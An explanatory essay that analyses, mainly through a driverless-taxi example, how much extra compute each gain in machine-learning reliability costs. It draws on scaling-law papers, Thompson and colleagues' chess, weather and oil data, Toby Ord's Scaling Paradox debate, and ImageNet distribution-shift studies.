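# Does reliable machine learning in the real world need exponentially more compute?

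## What robustness is and what exponential cost means

In machine learning, a program gets its behaviour from examples. Engineers choose a model, which is a large formula with many adjustable numbers, and a training procedure changes those numbers until the model's outputs fit the examples. Compute is the number of arithmetic operations needed to train the model (training compute) or to run it afterwards (inference compute).

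For years, more compute has improved the average scores of machine learning models, but a model with a good average can still fail badly on unusual inputs or when conditions have changed since training. A recurring argument holds that more compute does remove these failures, but that each further step in reliability takes a multiple of the compute the last one took. This growth is usually described as "exponential", a word people use for two nearly opposite claims.

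### A taxi in the sun and in the snow

Suppose a driverless taxi carries passengers around a sunny southern city, and its model learned from recordings of driving there. On 10% of trips, something goes wrong and a human operator has to take over.

Reliability is how rarely a system fails in the conditions where it operates, so this taxi is 90% reliable per trip. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, quotes the US standards institute NIST, which defines reliability as an item's ability to perform as required for a given time under given conditions. The 90% figure therefore means little without the city, the season and the length of the trip. Engineers often count reliability in nines. Each additional nine cuts the failure rate tenfold, as when success rises from 90% to 99%, or from 99% to 99.9%.

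Robustness is how well performance holds up when inputs or conditions differ from those in training. NIST, as quoted by CSET, describes it as a system's ability to "maintain its level of performance under a variety of circumstances". Suppose the company moves the taxi to a northern city in January and its failure rate rises from 10% to 30% in the snow. The snow is a distribution shift, a difference between the data a model learned from and the data it receives in use. Sunny trips are in-distribution because they come from the same source as the taxi's training recordings, and snowy trips are out-of-distribution.

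A self-driving car that handles snow well may still handle a dirty lens badly. CSET describes a Stanford project that scored more than 500 image models on five measures of robustness, including accuracy on slightly altered data and resistance to deliberate tampering. Almost all the changes to training that the researchers tried improved one measure and did little for the others. The main exception was starting from a model with broad prior training, which helped on all the measures. A claim that a model is robust therefore needs to specify what it is robust to.

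The long tail is the many kinds of event that are each rare but together make up a sizeable share of all cases. For the taxi, these include mattresses on the road, loose horses, and a police officer waving traffic through a red light. If there were 10,000 such kinds of event, each occurring independently on one trip in 100,000, about one trip in ten would include at least one of them. Hardly any of them would justify a week of an engineer's time on its own, and the company would need recordings of a million trips to have, on average, ten examples of each.

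An environment is stochastic when the same action in the same situation can lead to different results. For example, when the taxi waits behind a van at a green light, the van may pull away or its driver may get out to unload. This is a separate problem from the long tail. A mattress is rare, but the model can easily steer around it once it has enough examples. No number of examples will let the model predict for certain what the driver of a waiting van will do next, even though waiting vans are common.

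That leads to irreducible error, the error that remains with unlimited compute because of noise, missing information or wrong labels. A child behind a parked van, out of sight of every camera on the taxi, is missing information. Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, gives the idea a formula for systems that generate text. The ceiling on reliability is

R* = I(X;Y) / H(Y)

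where H(Y) is the uncertainty about the right output and I(X;Y) is the part of that uncertainty which the input resolves. Majumdar splits the gap below 1 into a part that more context would close and a part that comes from ambiguity in the task itself, which nothing closes. Carried over to the road, a camera on a lamp post could show the taxi the hidden child, so that failure belongs to the closable part, though compute alone would never close it. R* is a share of information, incidentally, and a value of 0.9 does not translate into a 10% failure rate.

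Irreducible error also depends on the training data. *LLMs on the Line* (2025), a study of how language models' errors on one dataset relate to their errors on another, defines the floor on a test set as the lowest error a model can reach there after learning from a particular training set. If the taxi learned only from sunny recordings, it would still have a floor on snowy roads even with unlimited compute, but adding recordings of snow would lower it.

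### How small errors add up over a trip

A taxi trip involves a series of decisions at junctions, merges and gaps in traffic. If the taxi gets each decision right with probability p, independently of the others, and one mistake spoils the trip, then the probability of completing a trip with t decisions is p^t. For 100 decisions, that probability is about 37% when p is 99% and about 90% when p is 99.9%.

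Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn the formula round to get the number of steps at which success falls to a chosen level s:

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

If the whole task must succeed half the time (s = 0.5), a model that is 99% accurate per step can handle 69 steps, and one that is 99.9% accurate can handle 693, about ten times as many. This is their argument against reading too much into flattening scores on short tests, since a gain from 99% to 99.9% is barely visible on a chart of single-step accuracy.

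Sinha and colleagues state the formula's strong assumptions and then test them. They gave language models a dictionary that paired words with numbers and asked for a running total, so the models didn't have to supply any knowledge or planning. Nearly all the models did the first step almost perfectly. When they had to answer without intermediate reasoning, even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, dropped below 50% within 15 turns, because accuracy per turn fell as the task went on. The researchers then planted wrong totals in the record of earlier turns. The more errors they planted, the worse the models did at turn 100. Larger models that answered without reasoning were still affected, but models that reason before they answer were not.

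So p^t can overestimate the chance of success. It can also underestimate it, since a taxi that drifts towards the kerb and steers back has made an error but can still complete the trip. As a rough description, p^t is fairly good. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) reports success against task length for 36 combinations of language model and task, and the compounding form fitted best in 28. In the other eight, accuracy followed a threshold or a cliff, with strong models staying near perfect up to some critical length.

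However, a good fit does not establish that the failure rate per step is constant. Toby Ord proposed a constant rate in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) for agents, which are language models that carry out tasks over many steps. On his hypothesis, an agent's success rate halves with every fixed increase in task length, so the length it manages 80% of the time is about a third of the length it manages half the time. Ord withdrew the idea in 2026 and concluded that the failure rate declines as a task goes on. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that the curve of success against task length cannot support that conclusion either.

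Pooled risk can fall even when the risk on each route stays constant. Suppose half the taxi's routes carry a 0.1% risk of failure per kilometre and the other half carry 5%. Over the first kilometre, the pooled risk is about 2.6%. After 100 kilometres, nearly every trip on the hard routes has failed, so the surviving trips are almost all on easy routes and the pooled risk is about 0.13%. The taxi appears to improve as it drives, but only the mix of routes has changed. Under assumptions that Zhao lists, repeated runs of the same task can distinguish this effect from real improvement, because they show how much tasks differ from one another.

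### Two claims that share a phrase

"Returns to compute are exponential" can mean that compute must grow exponentially for results to improve steadily, which makes continued improvement expensive. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) reports this pattern in five fields, including chess programs and weather forecasting.

The same words can also mean that failures fall exponentially as compute grows. That would be very good news, because each additional nine of reliability would require a fixed extra amount of compute instead of multiplying the total.

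Learning theory allows error to fall exponentially, at least in the number of examples. *A Theory of Universal Learning* (Bousquet, Hanneke and colleagues, 2020) proves that for any family of at least three candidate rules, the best achievable error falls in one of exactly three ways as the number of examples n grows: exponentially, as 1/n, or with no guaranteed speed.

Error falls exponentially when, for instance, the list of candidate rules is finite. If every wrong rule on the list errs on at least a share ε of cases, the chance that a given wrong rule fits n examples is at most (1 − ε)^n, which shrinks exponentially as n grows. Error falls more slowly, as 1/n, when the rule is a cutoff on a continuous scale, such as the exact distance at which the taxi must start to brake. There are always wrong cutoffs very close to the true one, and only examples that land in between can rule them out.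 When the candidates are all possible rules (strictly, all measurable functions), error still goes to zero, but for any learning method there are situations in which it does so arbitrarily slowly.

The theorem covers only the noise-free case, in which the family contains rules with error arbitrarily close to zero. It also relates error to the number of examples, whereas the argument about cost concerns compute. *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* (Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues, 2020) points out that if a network has to grow along with its data, compute grows at least as the square of the number of examples. Error that falls as 1/n with the number of examples n therefore falls at best as 1/√C with compute C.

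### Three curves

Write C for compute. Three formulas cover most of what people have in mind when they argue about this.

The log-linear score:

score = s + m·log10(C)

Multiplying compute by ten adds m points, however high the score already is.

The power law with a floor:

failure = e + a·C^(−b)

Here e is the irreducible error, a sets the scale, and b is the scaling exponent. Multiplying compute by a fixed factor divides the part of the failure rate above e by another fixed factor. The smaller b is, the more compute each improvement requires.

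Exponential decay:

failure = a·exp(−k·C)

Adding a fixed amount of compute divides the failure rate by a fixed factor. One can add a floor here too.

The log-linear curve suits scales with no upper limit, such as the ratings of chess programs. It can't hold indefinitely for accuracy, which can't exceed 100%. Suppose the taxi completes 70% of trips and each tenfold increase in compute adds 10 points. After three increases it completes 100%, and a fourth would take it to 110%. The problem starts below 100%. The taxi reaches 99% with 7.9 times the compute it had at 90%, and 99.9% with only 1.23 times the compute it had at 99%. Each additional nine would need a smaller proportional increase in compute than the one before, and the taxi would reach an infinite number of nines with ten times the compute it had at 90%.

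No one expects that, so the curve must bend before 100%. *The Shape of Learning Curves* (2021), a review of studies that measure error against the amount of training data, points out that a logarithmic curve must eventually fail for any bounded score, and gives this as one reason to doubt a well-known claim of logarithmic gains in image recognition. A straight line through benchmark results between 30% and 80% is therefore weak evidence of how much compute 99.9% would take.

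The power law is the usual choice for large neural networks. For networks trained with the best split of a compute budget, *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks* (2025) fits a power law with a floor to the loss, the measure of error that training reduces. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a treatment of deep learning theory, calls the law a local empirical model because different ranges can have different slopes. The review is more cautious and calls power laws only a good candidate, because the studies of deep networks it covers seldom tested any other form.

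Other curves sometimes fit better than a power law. The review describes an experiment with decision trees, a simple kind of model, on 121 datasets. An exponential with a floor had the lowest error in 64 cases, and a power law with a floor did in 13.

### What one nine costs

Take the power law without a floor, failure = a·C^(−b), and ask how much compute cuts the failure rate tenfold. If compute goes from C1 to C2, the failure rate falls by a factor of (C2/C1)^b. Setting that factor to 10 gives

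C2/C1 = 10^(1/b)

Each additional nine of reliability multiplies the required compute by the same factor, whether it is the first or the sixth, because that factor doesn't depend on the starting point or the constant a. By the same reasoning, halving the failure rate multiplies the required compute by 2^(1/b).

| Scaling exponent b | Compute to halve failures | Compute for one nine |
|---|---|---|
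| 1 | 2 times | 10 times |
| 0.5 | 4 times | 100 times |
| 0.25 | 16 times | 10^4 times |
| 0.1 | about 1,000 times | 10^10 times |
| 0.05 | about 1 million times | 10^20 times |

Whether another nine of reliability is practical therefore depends on b. It fits within an ordinary engineering budget at b = 1, but no proposed method could achieve it at b = 0.05.

Measured exponents have tended towards the lower rows. Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues plotted the error of published image classifiers on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs, against the operations each needed for one pass. The slope was −0.11, which means that compute grows as roughly the ninth power of performance (95% interval 7 to 13.9) and that an extra nine would take about a billion times the compute. Compute accounted for 43% of the variation, and the models differed in many other ways. Because the slope comes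 from comparing different designs, it is a poor guide to what one design would gain from scaling.

The figure of 0.05 comes from language models. Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), an essay on diminishing returns in AI, takes it from OpenAI's 2020 scaling-law paper, where halving the loss from 6 to 3 took about a million times the compute. The last row of the table needs careful reading because a language model's loss measures how badly it predicts the next piece of text and is not a failure rate. A small drop in loss can go with a large change in how often the model completes some task.

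The same power law looks exponential or polynomial depending on the unit of reliability. If N is the number of nines, so that the failure rate is 10^(−N), the compute needed is proportional to 10^(N/b), which is exponential in N. If we instead measure the taxi's reliability by M, the average number of trips between failures, the compute needed is proportional to M^(1/b), which is only polynomial in M. The forms differ because M is one divided by the failure rate, or 10^N, which makes N the logarithm of M. At b = 0.5, going from one failure in 10 trips to one in 1,000 multiplies M by 100 and compute by 100 squared, or 10,000, and the compute needed is the same whichever unit we use.

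Computer scientists tend to treat polynomial growth in compute as manageable and exponential growth as hopeless, so the choice of unit affects the debate more than it should. But Forethought points out that the powers in workable algorithms are rarely above 3, and that compute growing as the 20th power of accuracy is technically polynomial but still impractical.

Data may not show whether the compute needed grows polynomially or exponentially. Thompson and colleagues found in 2020 that polynomial curves explained their results best overall, but that exponential growth in compute was also plausible.

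If error instead decays exponentially with compute, each extra nine of reliability takes the same additional compute, ln(10)/k, so ten nines take ten times as much as one. A process that behaved this way would remove the worry about reliability, so any claim to have found one deserves close scrutiny.

### What a floor does to the price

The taxi in the earlier example starts with a 10% failure rate and b = 0.5. If the failure rate has no floor, reducing it to 1% takes 100 times the original compute, and reducing it to 0.1% takes 10,000 times.

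If 0.5% of trips fail for reasons that more compute cannot fix, only 9.5 points of the original 10% can shrink. Lowering the overall failure rate to 1% means cutting those 9.5 points to 0.5, a factor of 19, which at b = 0.5 takes 19 squared, or 361 times the compute. Reaching 0.6% takes about 9,000 times the compute. No amount of compute can lower the rate to 0.1%. That would require another remedy, such as a new sensor or a decision to avoid certain streets.

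Halving failures from 10% to 5% takes 4 times the compute without the floor and about 4.5 times with it. A team that had measured only that range could hardly tell which curve it was on, even though the two diverge widely at lower failure rates.

Fitting the formula to data does not settle whether the error has a floor. In *A Differential Theory of Quality–Resource Trade-offs for AI Model Selection*, Ignatov (2026) simulated curves with no floor, with measurements arranged as in typical published studies, and fitted the power law with a floor to them. The fits still produced floors, which made up from 1% to 98% of the error depending on the shape of the curve. Across 117 published curves, the median fitted share was 96%, but the simulated curves also produced shares that high. This is a single-author preprint, though the taxi's numbers make its warning easy to believe. A fitted e is not by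 itself evidence that more compute has stopped helping, and a curve that still looks straight may have a floor.

### Years per nine

Compute has not stood still. If the compute behind a system grows by a factor g every year, then after t years it has grown by g^t, and without a floor the failure rate has fallen by a factor of g^(bt). Setting that to 10 gives the time for one nine:

years per nine = (1/b) / log10(g)

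Exponential growth in compute therefore adds nines at a steady rate, which depends on b. Thompson, Ge and Manso likewise observe, in economic terms, that exponential growth in an input can overcome its diminishing returns.

Using figures from the research institute Epoch AI, Forethought estimated that compute for large models was growing about fourfold a year as of January 2025. At that rate, adding a nine takes 1.7 years if b = 1, 3.3 years if b = 0.5, and 33 years if b = 0.05.

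Better algorithms shorten the wait. The same estimates had them cutting the compute needed for a given result by a factor of about 3 each year. Forethought gives this little weight because it lowers the constant in front of the scaling law but doesn't change the exponent. That is right for a single improvement, but an improvement that recurs every year has the same effect in the formula as more hardware. It raises g to 12, so a nine at b = 0.5 takes under two years.

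Progress is no longer steady if the failure rate has a floor. With compute growing 4 times a year and b = 0.5, the taxi without a floor goes from 10% failures to 1% in 3.3 years and to 0.1% in 6.6. With a floor of 0.5%, it takes about 4.2 years to reach 1% and can never reach 0.1%. In both cases, someone has to pay for the growth in compute. Thompson, Ge and Manso warn that once computing power stops getting cheaper, cost rises in proportion to compute. The taxi with a floor would then need 361 times its original budget to go from 10% failures to 1%.

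## Chess, weather and language models: linear gains from exponential compute

The compute needed for each additional nine depends on b. Some of the longest records for estimating b come from fields older than large neural networks, such as computer chess, where programs go back to 1957. Thompson, Ge and Manso compared the performance of systems in five fields (chess, Go, weather forecasting, protein folding and oil exploration) with the computing power they used.

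The chess ratings come from games against humans until 2006 and from the World Computer Chess Championship afterwards, and compute is measured by the number of positions a program examines. For Go, each program's rating is inferred from its human opponent's rank and the handicap stones in the game. The weather data come from NOAA, the US weather agency, and pair the average error of its forecasts of daily high and low temperatures with the capacity of its supercomputers. The protein data come from CASP, a contest in which programs predict a protein's folded shape and receive up to 100 points for how closely it matches the real one. The measure for oil is the share of BP's exploratory offshore wells that were not dry.

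They then fitted a log-linear curve to each field, with these results:

| Field | Data points | Gain from ten times the compute | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 31 | 242 Elo points | 0.88 |
| Go | 104 | 246 Elo points | 0.49 |
| Temperature, 3 days ahead | 22 | 0.33°F less error | 0.94 |
| Temperature, 7 days ahead | 18 | 0.30°F less error | 0.73 |
| Protein folding | 5 | 6.7 points out of 100 | 0.87 |
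| BP's drilling success | 33 | 43 percentage points | 0.85 |

R² is the share of the variation in results that the fitted line accounts for. Thompson and colleagues interpret it as the contribution of compute, and conclude that in most of these fields compute mattered at least as much as everything else combined.

Such systems need so much compute because looking further ahead or simulating in finer detail multiplies the work. If each player has 10 possible moves, a chess program that looks four moves ahead must evaluate 10,000 positions, and one that looks six moves ahead must evaluate a million. If every extra move of lookahead adds about the same number of rating points, the rating rises linearly while compute grows exponentially. In weather forecasting, doubling the resolution of the simulated atmosphere takes about eight times the compute. Most of these systems search or simulate and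 learn little from examples, so their compute is closer to inference compute than to training compute.

### Does compute cause the gains?

Compute and performance both rose for decades, so they would correlate even if compute had no effect on performance. In the weather data, the calendar year accounts for 98% of the variation in the logarithm of NOAA's compute. A regression on compute therefore can't easily separate the effect of faster computers from that of better satellites, better equations or anything else that improved steadily over the same years.

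Thompson and colleagues acknowledge the problem and base their causal claim on engineering practice instead of statistics. NOAA can test the value of a faster computer by giving a one-hour calculation two hours to run, and it uses such tests to justify buying new machines. Thompson and colleagues add that the owners of these systems spent hundreds of millions of dollars on them, which would make little sense if the extra compute did nothing. These arguments make it very likely that compute improves forecasts, but they don't establish how much of the third of a degree is due to compute.

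The paper's appendix has a statistical check, which compares changes with changes. If performance jumps when compute jumps, a steady trend shared by both can't be the explanation. Most of the slopes shrink under this test:

- Go keeps 209 of its 246 points.
- The three-day forecast keeps 0.21 of its 0.33 degrees, but the forecasts for four to seven days ahead no longer show a statistically significant effect.
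- The effect on BP's drilling falls by half, to 22 percentage points.
- Chess falls to 93 points, and compute accounts for only 3% of the variation.

The test is harsh because, as Thompson and colleagues point out, it requires an immediate effect, whereas programmers may need time to exploit new hardware. Measurement noise can also push the slopes towards zero. For chess, an independent engineering estimate is close to the original slope. The team behind Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov, expected 200 points from each tenfold increase in speed.

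Even if the chess slope is about right, R² overstates how much compute contributed on its own. Thompson and colleagues cite a study that found a modern chess program would have reached Kasparov's level on an ordinary 1994 computer, several years before Deep Blue did so with vastly more compute. Yet their regression leaves only 12% of the variation to algorithms and everything else. Algorithms improved at the same time as machines got faster, so the regression counts the gains from both as gains from compute.

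The protein result rests on only five systems. Thompson and colleagues went through about 200 papers from the contest and could extract compute figures for no others. With so few points, the 95% interval around the slope of 6.7 runs from about 2 to about 11. Two of the five are versions of AlphaFold, DeepMind's learned system, so the line is also fitted across very different methods.

An experiment by Rosetta@home, a project that spreads protein calculations over tens of thousands of computers, comes closer to isolating the effect of compute because it applied increasing amounts to the same proteins with the same method. The paper's text gives gains of 3% to 8% for each tenfold increase, but its regression table has slopes of 0.003 to 0.008 on a scale from 0 to 1, or 0.3 to 0.8 points out of 100. If the table is right, ten times the compute added only 0.3 points on the hardest proteins, the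 kind in the main regression. Most of the 6.7 points would then come from better methods that happened to use more compute.

The oil figure is the hardest to take literally. A success rate can't rise by 43 points more than twice before it passes 100%, yet BP's compute grew about 200,000-fold between 1999 and 2020, which would imply a gain of roughly 230 points. These figures are compatible only because Thompson and colleagues also estimate that the success rate for a given amount of compute fell by 14 points a year, or 294 points over the same period. The compute estimate is therefore what remains after subtracting one very large trend from another. They had planned to study four companies but dropped three because the data were too sparse or looked unreliable.

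### Elo points and lost games

Chess has the most useful result for reliability, though the rating scale obscures it. An Elo rating predicts the results of games between two players. If one player is rated d points above the other, the stronger player's expected score per game is

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as half. Dividing the stronger player's expected score by the weaker player's gives the odds, which are 10^(d/400). Every 400 points multiply the odds by ten, so Elo is a logarithm of the odds. A straight line of Elo against the logarithm of compute is therefore a power law between odds and compute.

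Ten times the compute adds 242 points, which multiplies the odds by 10^(242/400), or about 4. Now suppose the program plays an opponent who never improves, and count each point it drops as a failure. When failures are rare, the failure rate is almost the same as the odds against the program, so

failure ≈ a·C^(−242/400)

The scaling exponent b is about 0.6, so each additional nine takes 10^(400/242), or about 45, times the compute. This approximation is a little low at the start, where going from 90% to 99% takes about 53 times the compute. The slope for Go gives almost the same exponent and about 42 times the compute per nine.

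The regression line shows that chess needs exponentially more compute for linear gains in rating points. The same line shows that each additional nine, measured by games lost to a fixed opponent, takes less compute than it would at b = 0.5. Both descriptions are correct, but only the second is about reliability.

Thompson and colleagues also fitted power laws directly to the ratings and got a small exponent, 0.05, for both games. This exponent isn't comparable to the b that determines how much more compute each extra nine of reliability requires, because the Elo scale has no natural zero. Adding 1,000 points to every rating would change the exponent without changing any predicted result.

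The figure of 45 depends on the slope used. With the Deep Blue team's 200 points, b is 0.5 and a nine takes 100 times the compute. With the 93 points from the test on changes, b is 0.23 and a nine takes about 20,000 times the compute. The conversion also assumes that the Elo formula still holds when one side almost always wins, where there are few upsets to check it against, and that the opponent doesn't improve. If every program in a championship gets ten times the compute and benefits equally, their expected results don't change.

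### Two curves through the same weather data

A temperature error does have a natural zero, so it makes sense to ask whether a log-linear curve or a power law fits it better. Thompson and colleagues fitted both. For three-day forecasts, R² was 0.94 for the log-linear curve and 0.92 for the power law, which had an exponent of only 0.036. For six and seven days ahead, the two values of R² were the same to two decimal places. (They aren't strictly comparable, because one fit explains the error and the other its logarithm.)

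The error hasn't changed enough to distinguish the log-linear curve from the power law. The average three-day error fell by less than half, from 5.8°F in 1972 to 3.0°F in 2017. From there, ten times the compute would bring it to 2.67°F on the log-linear curve and 2.76°F on the power law. That 0.09°F gap is about half the typical scatter around the fitted line. NOAA's compute grew by about 50% a year, so a tenfold increase takes nearly six years. At that rate, the gap would take about 17 years to reach a third of a degree.

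The two curves nevertheless differ greatly in how much compute they predict the next big improvement will need. Cutting the error from 3 degrees to 1.5 takes about 35,000 times the compute on the log-linear curve and about 300 million times on the power law. Future weather forecasts would therefore need more compute under the power law, even though the exponential relationship, which Thompson and colleagues present as a departure from the power laws economists usually assume, sounds worse.

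The log-linear curve also reaches zero error after about nine more tenfold increases in compute. A shallow power law, perhaps with a floor, is therefore the safer guess, although the data don't establish it.

Neither curve describes how often forecasts fail badly. An average error of 3 degrees can come from many small misses or from mostly good forecasts and a few terrible ones. A farmer worried that frost will kill a crop cares mainly about the terrible ones. The record also comes from physical simulations, and learned weather models may follow a different curve.

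### A million times the compute for half the loss

The exponent of 0.05 for language models comes from *The Scaling Paradox*, a Forethought essay by Oxford researcher Toby Ord. The paradox is that AI has improved very quickly over time but very slowly per unit of compute. Ord argues that companies increased compute so fast that progress looked impressive anyway. GPT-3 used about 70 times as much compute as GPT-2, and GPT-4 about 70 times as much as GPT-3. With an exponent of 0.05, each 70-fold increase lowers the loss by only 19%.

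Ord argues that the famous charts in OpenAI's 2020 paper make this hard to see. Both axes are logarithmic and scaled so that the line runs from corner to corner. Any power law would look the same, whether its exponent was 1 or 0.05. Readers have to check the numbers on the axes to notice that compute grows a millionfold while the loss falls from 6 to 3.

The same charts imply that the amount of training text must grow as the 11th power of accuracy (one divided by the loss), and the number of adjustable parameters in the model as the 13th power. Compute has an even higher power because a larger model needs more operations for every piece of text. Lu (2026), in *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings*, gives the general formula. If the loss falls with model size at exponent α and with data at exponent β, and the developer splits the compute between them in the best way,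 the exponent for compute is

κ = αβ / (α + β)

This is the same as adding the powers, since 1/κ = 1/α + 1/β. The powers 11 and 13 add up to 24, not far from the 20 that Ord takes from OpenAI's measured curve.

Ord also looks at DeepMind's 2022 Chinchilla study of compute-optimal training. Its curve bends on a chart where a power law would be a straight line, and Ord concludes that the compute needed grows even faster than a power law predicts. But a power law with a floor, the form Lu uses, would produce the same bend, so whether the bend is a bad sign depends on what the floor consists of.

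### Why loss is not a failure rate

The loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to each word that actually came next (strictly, each token, which may be part of a word). A loss of 6 corresponds to a typical probability of about 1 in 400, and a loss of 3 to about 1 in 20. The millionfold increase in compute therefore halved the loss and raised the typical probability of the actual next word about 20-fold. Loss is logarithmic, like Elo, and both gains look much larger when converted to a scale that isn't.

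Much of the floor exists because text is partly unpredictable. Many words could follow "the taxi stopped outside the", and no model can predict with certainty which one a particular writer chose. If the writer put "hotel" and the model assigns "station" a higher probability, the loss goes up, even though the model hasn't made a mistake that a user would care about.

The loss is also an average over many kinds of text. *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs* (2025) points out that models may improve more on some kinds than on others, and proposes a way to measure which gaps between them close with scale and which persist or widen. Text about rare situations makes up little of the average, so a model could improve on it a lot or not at all with little effect on the overall loss.

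Finally, a smooth fall in loss can produce a sudden rise in ability. Suppose a task has 50 steps with only one right continuation at each, and the model's average loss at those steps is L. The chance that it gets all 50 right is e^(−50L), which is 0.7% when L is 0.1, 8% when L is 0.05 and 61% when L is 0.01. Someone who tested only whole tasks would see the model fail almost every time for a long while and then improve fairly quickly.

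This supports a common reply to Ord, that abilities cross thresholds and the loss curve doesn't show when. But the reply is weaker once success is common, because the same formula then gives a failure rate of approximately 50L, which falls only as fast as the loss on those steps. Going from 99% to 99.9% success requires a tenfold cut in L, which takes 10^(1/b) times the compute, where b is the exponent for the steps that matter in this task. That exponent could be much higher than 0.05, or lower. It can't be read from the average loss, so failures at this level of reliability have to be measured directly.

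### What Ord's critics replied

Another reply is that customers pay for what a model can do, and the value of that may grow much faster than the loss falls. Ord accepted this possibility in the original essay, writing that financial returns might still scale very well. If they grew faster than compute, the returns from each training run could fund a larger one.

The argument came up again in February 2026 on the Effective Altruism Forum, in *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (Tremlett and Ord, 2026). Ben West commented on two OpenAI graphs in which the company's compute and revenue both tripled each year. He read them as a claim that exponentially rising costs are fine because the value delivered also rises exponentially.

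Ord doubted that the first graph explained the second. If compute caused the revenue, revenue would have to scale with compute with an exponent of almost exactly 1.0, even as companies changed how they used their compute. He found that hard to believe because revenue depends on competition, prices and the supply of new customers. He thought it more likely that revenue determined how much compute OpenAI could afford, or that the company set its prices to match its spending.

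Ord's objection is reasonable, and two years of matching growth can't show which way the causation runs. But the dispute matters less for reliability than it seems, because revenue determines whether a company can pay for the next nine of reliability, not how much compute it requires. Customers may also pay well for a system that still fails often if its failures are cheap to fix.

Ord also argued in the same thread that benchmark scores have become less representative of abilities that nobody is measuring, because much of the recent progress came from reinforcement learning. In this method, a model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that earns a reward. It works best where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and programming. If Ord is right, models can cross thresholds on well-tested tasks without becoming more dependable on unusual ones.

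Ord also says the scaling law may continue to hold even as adding more chips stops being worthwhile. GPT-4.5 is a possible example. In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, he described reports that OpenAI was disappointed with the model after using ten times the compute of GPT-4, though he acknowledged that its real quality was disputed. At b = 0.05, a tenfold increase in compute lowers the loss by only 11%, so the model could disappoint even if the scaling law held exactly.

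### How much cheaper compute gets

The reply most relevant to cost is that a given result takes less compute and money every year. A scaling law relates performance to the amount of computation, but the cost also depends on how efficient the hardware and software are. Lu argues that under the scaling laws, progress therefore requires efficiency to keep doubling, much as the chip industry came to depend on Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip.

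Estimates of how quickly efficiency improves differ by a factor of ten. Lu cites an estimate that better algorithms halved the compute needed for a fixed score in image classification every 16 months between 2012 and 2019, a gain of about 1.7 times a year. Epoch AI estimates that algorithms bring a gain of about 3 times a year. Lu also cites the 2025 AI Index, which found that the cost of running a language model at the level of GPT-3.5 on a standard test fell by a factor of more than 280 in two years, or about 17 a year.

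The table gives the waiting times these rates would imply if spending stayed flat and efficiency were the only thing improving.

| Gain in efficiency per year | Time for one nine at b = 0.6 | Time to halve the loss at b = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7 times (image-classification algorithms) | 7.3 years | 27 years |
| 3 times (algorithms, Epoch AI) | 3.5 years | 13 years |
| 17 times (price of running a language model) | 1.4 years | 4.9 years |

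The last row is probably too hopeful for this purpose. Lu warns that the image-classification and language-model figures aren't directly comparable, since one measures algorithms for training and the other the price of using a finished model. All three rates also describe how quickly the compute or money needed for things AI can already do falls. Being able to match last year's model at a seventeenth of the price doesn't mean that the price of reaching a failure rate nobody has yet achieved falls equally fast.

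Lu's own model produces a similar spread. It assumes a scaling exponent of 0.063 and a developer whose energy budget stays the same each year. After ten years, the part of the loss above the floor is 14% lower if efficiency doesn't improve, 31% lower if it doubles every 16 months, and 82% lower if it improves at the rate from the AI Index. The assumed rate of efficiency improvement matters more in this model than any plausible correction to the exponent.

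Hardware gains come on top of better algorithms. Thompson and colleagues estimate that the computing power a dollar buys grew by about 48% a year for chess systems and more than doubled each year for Go systems, possibly because Go programs moved to graphics processors. Even so, the hardware behind the leading chess programs became more expensive until Deep Blue's matches with Kasparov in 1996 and 1997, and its cost fell only after the programs had beaten the best human player.

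Ord doesn't dispute that costs have fallen. In the interview he says that they will eventually hit a floor, that nobody knows where it is, and that costs might stop falling while some abilities are still too expensive for almost any use. In the February thread he guessed that compute would contribute about half as much to AI progress as it had since 2020, and he expected an appreciable slowdown from 2027 onwards, not in 2026. He allowed that a new way of using compute might take over when the current ones run out, as has already happened at least once. His forecast is about the pace of progress in general, and such a slowdown would lengthen the wait for each nine of reliability without changing the number of operations it takes.

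## Image classifiers on new data: robustness compared with accuracy

If a taxi learned to drive in the sun, more compute lowers its failure rate in the sun at a pace set by b. Its failure rate in the snow might fall at the same pace, more slowly or faster. Image classifiers, programs that name the object in a photograph, have the longest record on this question because researchers have tested hundreds of them on both familiar photographs and new ones.

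### History: new test images, 2019 to 2021

For almost ten years, researchers compared classifiers on the same test images, mainly from ImageNet and CIFAR-10, a collection of much smaller pictures. Developers kept whichever design scored best on those images, so the scores might have become inflated. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues checked this in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) by collecting new test images in the same way as the originals. For ImageNet, they took photographs from the same website and a similar period and gave paid workers the original labelling instructions. The new test sets had 10,000 images for ImageNet and 2,000 for CIFAR-10.

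Every classifier did worse on the new images. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points on ImageNet and by 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10. The best ImageNet model fell from 83% to 72%. Its top-five accuracy, which counts an answer as correct if the right label is among the model's top five guesses, fell from 96% to 90%, a loss equal to about five years of progress.

Tuning to the old images is unlikely to explain the drop in accuracy on the new images. If it did, later models should have lost more accuracy, because they had been through more tuning, but they lost less. Each point gained on the old images came with a gain of 1.1 points on the new ImageNet images and 1.7 on the new CIFAR-10 images, and the ranking of the models hardly changed. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder. When they kept only the easiest candidate photographs, the models recovered almost all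 of their original accuracy.

*Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) compared 204 ImageNet models under 213 test conditions. Some conditions used unaltered photographs from new sources, such as video frames, and others used images with artificial noise, blur or fog. Many of the models used techniques meant to make them robust, but techniques that helped with the artificial changes often did not help with the unaltered photographs. Among models without such techniques, ordinary ImageNet accuracy closely predicted accuracy on the new photographs, with an R² between 0.83 and 1.00 on four new datasets.

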